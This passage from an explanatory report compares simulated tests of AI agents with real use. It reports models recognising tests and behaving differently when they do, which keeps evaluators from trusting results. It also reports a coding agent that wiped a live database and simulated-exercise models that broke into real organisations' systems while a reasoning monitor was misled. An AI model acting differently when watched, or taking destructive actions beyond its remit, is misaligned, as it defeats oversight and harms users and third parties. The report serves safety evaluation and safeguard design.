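A simulation can also change the behaviour of the agent inside it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test sessions as tests, depending on the kind of test, and 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were easy to spot because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called solution.py. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all tell tests from real use much better than chance.

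A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In two groups of tests for misbehaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% of sessions in one group and 26.8% in the other, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real traffic, warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such reasoning is weak reassurance.

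It is less clear whether models behave better when they recognize a test. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), models can take fewer covert actions in tests when they reason about being tested, and more when that reasoning is removed. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports a similar experiment by Anthropic. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that a scenario was artificial, misbehaviour increased in some cases, although the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, so evaluators cannot apply a standard correction to test results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because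 the model mentioned being tested so often.

This undermines tests of how an agent will behave in future, but mostly doesn't affect dry runs of a particular action. Once an agent has proposed a command to delete 1,200 orders, the command does the same thing to a copy of the database as to the real one, whatever the agent believes. The software must then run that exact command on the real database and not ask the agent to write it again. A dry run is less reliable if the action starts another agent, or a program that checks whether it is running in a simulation, because either could behave differently in the trial. An agent that expects a dry run could also choose an action whose harm the trial won't reveal.

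The most promising remedy for tests of conduct is to start from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues did this, all three of their measures of how often the model recognized a test came within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. But only a company with many users has such conversations, and the method regenerates just the next response, so it can miss behavior that develops over a longer exchange. Public chat records can replace private ones, but the forecasts are then less accurate.

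### The live system is mistaken for the test system

On 28 July 2026, a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal web project. In a Reddit post quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer said this happened "within 10 mins" of trying Claude Code and that weaker models had never done it.

According to Antipov, the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma can make this comparison using a *shadow database*, a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead.

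Prisma reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated files Prisma used to rebuild the database didn't contain them. The agent then stopped, worked out what had happened and told the developer it was to blame. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site.

The destructive command was a kind of preview, since it was meant to list differences. A rule that allowed previews without approval would have let it through. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to recognise the live address in what looked like a harmless comparison, much as in the PocketOS case. This account rests on one developer's post, but Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar accident, in which the test destroyed real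 files.

An agent may also be less careful if it is told that it is in a simulation. The harmful Python package came from one of several security exercises in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to the models' false belief that these systems were part of the exercise.

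In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying the explanation had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 session with evidence edited to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

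The model's stated belief could also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic found that a monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The simulation can't show whether they would behave better on a real system or convince themselves that it was simulated too.

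The best protection is to make sure an agent can't do harm if it mistakes the live system for a test. An agent working on a test system shouldn't have a password for the live one, and an agent that only needs to read live data shouldn't be able to change it. These limits work whatever the agent believes, but only if people set them up correctly, which didn't happen in Anthropic's exercises. People could catch some of these mistakes by trying to reach the internet from the test system before the agent starts. Once the agent has to change the live system as part of its job, separation ends and the agent needs other safeguards, such as delayed deletion.

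### When is a small real trial better evidence?

Real use contains everything that a simulation leaves out. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) says that real use gives the most faithful feedback but is expensive, risky and hard to run many times in parallel. A small real trial is therefore most useful when the main doubt is about something the simulator lacks and each mistake would do little harm.

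Running more simulations reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a simulator that is consistently wrong. Suppose a company tests its agent on a million of the easiest simulated customers in the study by Zhou and colleagues. It would measure a success rate of 77.8% very precisely, but the rate with people was 63.6%. If it instead tried 100 conversations with real people and 64 succeeded, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was between roughly 54% and 73%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the simulated rate is too high.

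Trials with real customers are a poor way to test for rare disasters. If none of n independent cases causes harm, the true rate of harm is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a trial with 300 customers can rule out a rate above about 1%. Ruling out a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would take 30 million conversations, and if the catastrophe did happen at that rate, the trial would be expected to cause three. Simulation is better here because testers can create the dangerous situation on purpose. Williams and colleagues suggest selecting conversations in which failure is more likely, then correcting the estimated rate for that selection.

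Limits on money or users in a real trial cap the damage. With 200 purchases of at most $5 each, an agent can waste no more than $1,000, as long as something other than the agent enforces both limits. But small trials can miss problems that appear only at full scale. A $5 order won't move a market, and it may not trigger the checks that a bank applies to a $50,000 payment.

Suppose a company wants to delete the old orders of 10,000 customers. It could make a backup, delete the orders of five customers who have agreed to take part, and wait for the next monthly finance report. The trial would reveal the alarming email and the broken report, even if nobody had thought to include either in a copy. The company could then restore the orders. A trial like this would be a poor way to find out whether an agent leaks customers' data, because the first leak would harm somebody.
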